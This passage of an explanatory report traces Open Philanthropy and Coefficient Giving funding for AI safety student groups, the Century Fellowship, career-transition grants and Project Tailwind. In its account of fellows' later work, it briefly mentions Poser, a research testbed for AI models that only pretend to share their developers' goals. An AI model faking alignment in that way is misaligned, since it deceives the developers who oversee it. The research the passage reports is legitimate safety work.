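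The decision about paying students then passed to the Centre, which had no system for paying part-time organizers and did not immediately create one. It was considering offering such pay later, and meanwhile covered group expenses under more detailed rules than Open Philanthropy's. It had already taken over the only two full-time EA organizers that summer. One student, the sole organizer of a group, wrote that a part-time grant had been the most important thing in getting it started, and feared that only well-off students would be able to organize. Another reader cited a survey reported in *The Guardian* in 2024, in which 56 percent of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. Many fellows had spent almost exactly that much time on their groups, and few students could manage both.

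### The AI safety groups move to Kairos

Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups for another seven months because at first it saw no obvious organization to take them over. In July 2025 it closed the fellowship and passed most of the groups to Kairos. It said that organizers had benefited from more active support than it had been able to give. Zabel had raised nearly the same concern in 2022.

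Kairos merged the funding with a mentoring program it already ran and called the result the Pathfinder Fellowship. New groups got $500 at first, then a budget that the organizers drew up with an experienced mentor. Groups without a legal entity now received the money through a nonprofit sponsor, BERI, on a spending card with a limit instead of in a student's bank account. Kairos expected this to simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track. It promised similar amounts per group and a broadly similar bar for acceptance. Experienced organizers could apply for money without the mentoring. Only selected graduate students could get a stipend.

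Decisions also became faster. Kairos expected its autumn 2026 application, *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, to take about an hour, including two recorded answers, and promised decisions within a week of the deadline, mostly without a call.

The program kept growing after it stopped paying undergraduates. Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in autumn 2025, according to Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, and by 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 in its early days. But interest in AI safety rose sharply over the same period, and paid groups might have grown even faster, so this growth doesn't show that stipends had been useless.

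In 2026 Kairos also reported finding about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs. It had an AI agent search for them and checked each case by hand. The figure covers everything Kairos runs, including its research mentorship program, which was expecting over 500 participants in a single round, so Pathfinder's share could be small. Kairos believed it deserved most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80, partly because many had not dealt with any other AI safety program, but it had no comparison group. One reader asked how Kairos would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. Another, who ran a university group, answered that Kairos screened for motives. This second reader added that training one person who sped up AI companies for every safety researcher would still be worthwhile because far fewer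 people work on safety, but the first reader was not persuaded.

Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, again for all its programs. That is more than eight times what the organizer fellowship had awarded by April 2024. Kairos planned to spend some of it on regional organizers who would each serve several groups, so paid organizing is coming back, but with professionals doing it instead of undergraduates.

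In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Open Philanthropy had funded organizers between 2022 and 2024 at at least nine of the 36 colleges on their priority list, including Duke, Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt. Some of that money probably went to EA groups, which may still exist, but it evidently did not produce a lasting AI safety group at those colleges. Chin and Rodskog, whose search for founders is funded by Kairos, attributed the lack of groups to the fear of starting something alone and the hours it takes, especially for able students with other ambitions. They offered to send experienced organizers to do some of the work for promising new groups.

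## The Century Fellowship

The Century Fellowship opened alongside the organizer fellowship in mid-2022 and was far more generous. It paid a small number of people for two years to do whatever they thought would most improve the long-term future. Fellows had to do this full-time, which ruled out most undergraduates who weren't about to finish or leave their degrees.

The Century Fellowship was originally meant partly to make community building a career that talented people would choose and stay in. Zabel pointed out that student organizers had to master difficult subjects, mentor other students and resolve personal conflicts, usually without a full-time manager. The best organizers could find more prestigious and secure jobs elsewhere. She thought longer-term support, on top of good pay, would attract and keep more people who suited the work. But Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund researchers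 and founders. Bergal said in August 2022 that the team had funded a mix so far, including several people she wasn't sure how to categorize, and that she didn't know what the eventual balance would be.

### Choosing people without a finished plan

Open Philanthropy had four selection criteria. Candidates should be early in their careers or have recently changed direction, so that they would especially benefit from support and flexibility. They should want to spend their careers on problems that affect the long-term future. They had to show strong signs of having the skills their plans required, through past work or an exceptional application. They also had to be ambitious.

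It makes sense to want more ambition in researchers and founders than in student organizers, who introduce a whole campus to the ideas. But some fellows would also run student groups, and the published criteria did not include truth-seeking, which Bergal had put first for organizers.

Staff judged the candidate more than the plan, which they expected to "change a lot", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*. An applicant could simply propose to contribute to research on AI risk and list a few things to look into. Suggested projects included an international contest for tools that trace where a biological agent was engineered, and a publishing company for books on important topics.

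One of five staff members (Bergal, Stern, Rose, Zabel and Kasey Shibayama) took the lead on each application. The staff often relied heavily on references and advisers, such as colleagues or people at organizations they worked with, especially in fields they knew less well. They could hardly have avoided this with no fixed project to assess, but it probably favored people their contacts already knew. Bergal said the bar was much higher than for a grant to a specific project. Many applicants who missed it got a project grant instead.

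### The terms

Fellows received at least $100,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for personal development and productivity, and money for travel to conferences. Those in the United States also got $14,050 a year for health insurance, which Open Philanthropy calculated as $10,000 for the insurance and $4,050 for the tax on the payment. Their total was therefore at least $124,050 a year before travel money.

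Fellows who wanted to start a company or nonprofit could get seed funding, including pay for up to five full-time collaborators. The fellows proposed the collaborators' pay and Open Philanthropy approved it. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for group expenses, at least two and a half times what groups in the organizer fellowship commonly spent. Open Philanthropy also offered legal and tax advice and, if there was room, at least a month in a shared office with catered meals.

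A fellow could take a job or keep an existing one, but then Open Philanthropy only topped up the salary to $100,000. Someone earning $20,000, for example, got $80,000 from Open Philanthropy.

The fellowship seems to have stopped offering help with immigration. In August 2022, a reader of the launch announcement described it as one of very few options for independent researchers who wanted help getting permission to work in the United States or Britain. By the time the program closed, Open Philanthropy still accepted applicants from any country but said it could not sponsor visas.

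Fellows could leave at any time if they lost interest in the program's goals, but the published rule for repaying money almost certainly contains a mistake. Open Philanthropy asked them to return their yearly funding multiplied by the number of months worked that year plus three, divided by twelve. For a fellow on $100,000 who left after five months, the sum is:

$100,000 × (5 + 3) / 12 = $66,667

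Taken literally, the rule would require the fellow to return $66,667 and keep $33,333, which is less than five months' pay. It would also make people repay more the longer they stayed. But Open Philanthropy explained the rule as paying for three additional months after a fellow left, which gave the fellow money to live on while looking for something else. On this more sensible reading, the fellow keeps eight months' pay, or $66,667, and returns $33,333, and anyone who left nine months or more into a year owed nothing.

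### The 2022 cohort

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,889,027 over two years for the 2022 cohort, an amount it updated in June 2023. The total covers seven of the eight fellows, who received about $270,000 each on average, not much less than the cost of a full American undergraduate scholarship. The eighth, Ashley Lin, was funded by the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer program for high school students that she had co-founded.

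The standard benefits for an American fellow came to $248,100 over two years, so the average left only about $22,000 for everything else. Some fellows may have cost less because they lived abroad or had a salary, which would have left more for others. Even so, the total could not have covered many collaborators, so either few fellows hired anyone or Open Philanthropy paid for most of the hiring through separate grants.

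Judging by the fellows' short biographies, five of the eight were doing or planning some kind of community building. Three of those five had run effective altruism groups, at Stanford, Oxford and Columbia. The other three fellows worked on AI risk or wanted to. At least six of the eight had been at those three universities, which is about what one would expect from a selection process that relied on references from people in the field.

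Several fellows have since done well-documented work on AI. Hjalmar Wijk left an Oxford doctorate to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems' capabilities. He is now its chief scientist, according to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk*. He tries to determine which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so that METR knows what to test for.

Joshua Clymer took leave from a mathematics degree at Columbia to do AI safety research, starting with mentors in the field. Clymer was a project manager at the Center for AI Safety and later worked on threat modeling at METR (METR's *Josh Clymer*), before moving to Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. Much of Clymer's research is on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe. A witness cited one of Clymer's safety case papers in testimony for a Senate hearing, according to MATS's *Joshua Clymer*, a profile from a research mentorship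 program. Clymer also worked on Poser, a testbed for studying AI models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

Olivia Jimenez led programs to build up AI safety research at American and Indian universities, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Olivia Jimenez*. Jimenez later ran special projects and recruitment at the British government's AI Security Institute, then became communications manager at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington (IFP's *Olivia Jimenez*).

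Kuhan Jeyapragasan co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs educational programs and supports AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists four grants to the organization, totaling about $2.2 million.

Open Philanthropy's biographies of the other four fellows mostly describe what they were doing or planning at the time. Julia Karbing, for example, was starting AI Safety Hub, a team to build the AI safety movement.

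This group was already impressive when Open Philanthropy chose it. Wijk had worked on AI risk at two research institutes, and Jeyapragasan had co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Both might well have ended up in similar jobs without the fellowship. It may have had a larger effect on Clymer, who interrupted a degree, though a six-month research grant might have been enough for that.

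There was probably a second cohort, since applications stayed open until September 2023 and Open Philanthropy referred to the program's cohorts in the plural. Its members and cost are unclear. Bergal had also said that someone on the team would probably review the program after it had run for a while, and probably share the results with Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, who approved its longtermist grants. The team does not appear to have published a review.

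### Paying for people or for projects

Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications on September 14, 2023, a little over a year after the program opened. The team had concluded that grants that were shorter, tied to specific activities, or both made more sense in almost all cases, so a separate program was an inefficient use of staff time. Coefficient Giving attributes the closure mainly to these reasons and not to the fall in available funding. This is believable, because the 2022 cohort cost less than $1 million a year.

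The team probably made its decision because staff kept meeting applicants who would do about as well with an ordinary grant. It can't have relied on completed fellowships, since the first fellows were only about halfway through. The 2022 cohort gives some support for this explanation. Karbing was starting an organization and Jeyapragasan was running university programs, and a funder could have supported both as projects. Fellows who were still exploring could have started with six months of funding.

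A short first grant lets a funder see how someone does before committing the rest of the money. Open Philanthropy could have given each fellow $67,500 for the first six months, and the remaining $202,500 only if those months went well. If half of the fellows had earned the renewal, the average cost would have fallen from $270,000 to about $169,000, and the same budget could have funded 60 percent more people. The renewal rate is a guess, but at a similar rate, guaranteeing two years would be worth the extra cost only if it attracted much better people or helped them do much better work.

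The real saving would have been smaller, because the fellowship cost less when a fellow found a job. In effect, it was insurance that guaranteed fellows $100,000 a year. Fellows whose projects were going well would use the full amount, as intended. But so would fellows whose projects were going badly and who couldn't find other work, and Open Philanthropy had no obvious way to stop paying them as long as they kept working toward the program's goals.

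Short grants also have drawbacks, mostly for the people who receive them. Someone who gives up a job for six months of funding soon has to apply again, which is a reason to pick work that shows results quickly or to take a secure job at an AI company instead. The funder's priorities may also change before the renewal. These are serious problems for the program's original purpose, since few people with good alternatives would try to build a career in community building on a series of six-month grants.

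But an organization can also offer that security by hiring people. The grants to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative paid for specific programs and also supported a place where people could work for years. People who work there have colleagues and a manager, which Zabel had noticed student organizers lacked. The team was probably right to prefer ordinary grants for most fellows. The strongest case for two years of unrestricted funding is a researcher with an unusual idea that no organization wants to take on and that can't be tested in six months. Such people exist, but there may not be enough of them to justify a separate program.

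### Grants for changing careers

Open Philanthropy kept a less generous program for individuals, which it now calls career development and transition funding. It launched the program in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study, and later explicitly opened it to people further along in their careers and to internships, independent study and periods of exploration (*Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition*). Most of these grants last less than a year, though doctoral funding can run much longer. They can cover tuition, which the Century Fellowship did not.

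According to its *Support for career development and transitions*, Open Philanthropy recommended $6,725,013 for such grants between 2022 and 2024. That is about three and a half times what it recommended for the 2022 fellows.

Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement, each up to 250 words, and a budget, and explain how the activity would help them into a useful career. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* also requires that the money make a difference, so staff may turn down a promising applicant who already has equivalent support. This test is stricter than the Century Fellowship's, which required only that a candidate would especially benefit from more support and flexibility.

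The experience of one recipient, Bryce Cai, suggests that a short grant can leave room for a change of plan. Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology startup, received living expenses for three to six months to move into technical AI safety. Cai planned to work through introductory research projects but was offered an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and took it with Coefficient Giving's support. The internship, during which Cai built a test of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins, led to a full-time job. Cai estimates that the move into AI safety would have come several months later without the grant. Coefficient Giving picked this example for its own website, so it is unlikely to be typical, but Cai's estimate of the grant's effect is modest and believable.

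The program was still open in 2026. That May, Coefficient Giving began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses and offers similar grants. Coefficient Giving expected the arrangement to last several weeks and kept the final decisions. It also pays other organizations to run fellowships, courses and events for people at any career stage, according to a University of Washington funding notice, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026).

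### Money for founders in 2026

Coefficient Giving now offers people who want to start something far more than the Century Fellowship did. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024, and staff time was still its main constraint (Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026)).

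The smallest Tailwind grants give founders $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months to develop an idea, build a team and test the approach. Founders don't need a legal entity to get one, and they can apply for more funding after three months if the work is going well. Later grants range from $2 million to over $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To find founders, Coefficient Giving is also using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals (Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*).

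Tailwind's smallest grants partly revive the idea of backing people before their plans are settled, but with much more money and a shorter first commitment. Tailwind is also much narrower than the Century Fellowship, because founders must aim directly at catastrophic risks from AI and explain convincingly how their work would reduce them. People without long careers can apply, but Coefficient Giving is especially interested in technical ability, deep research expertise and experience building organizations, and it sees staff at leading AI companies as promising founders. It refers newcomers to BlueDot Impact's courses and 80,000 Hours' AI resources.
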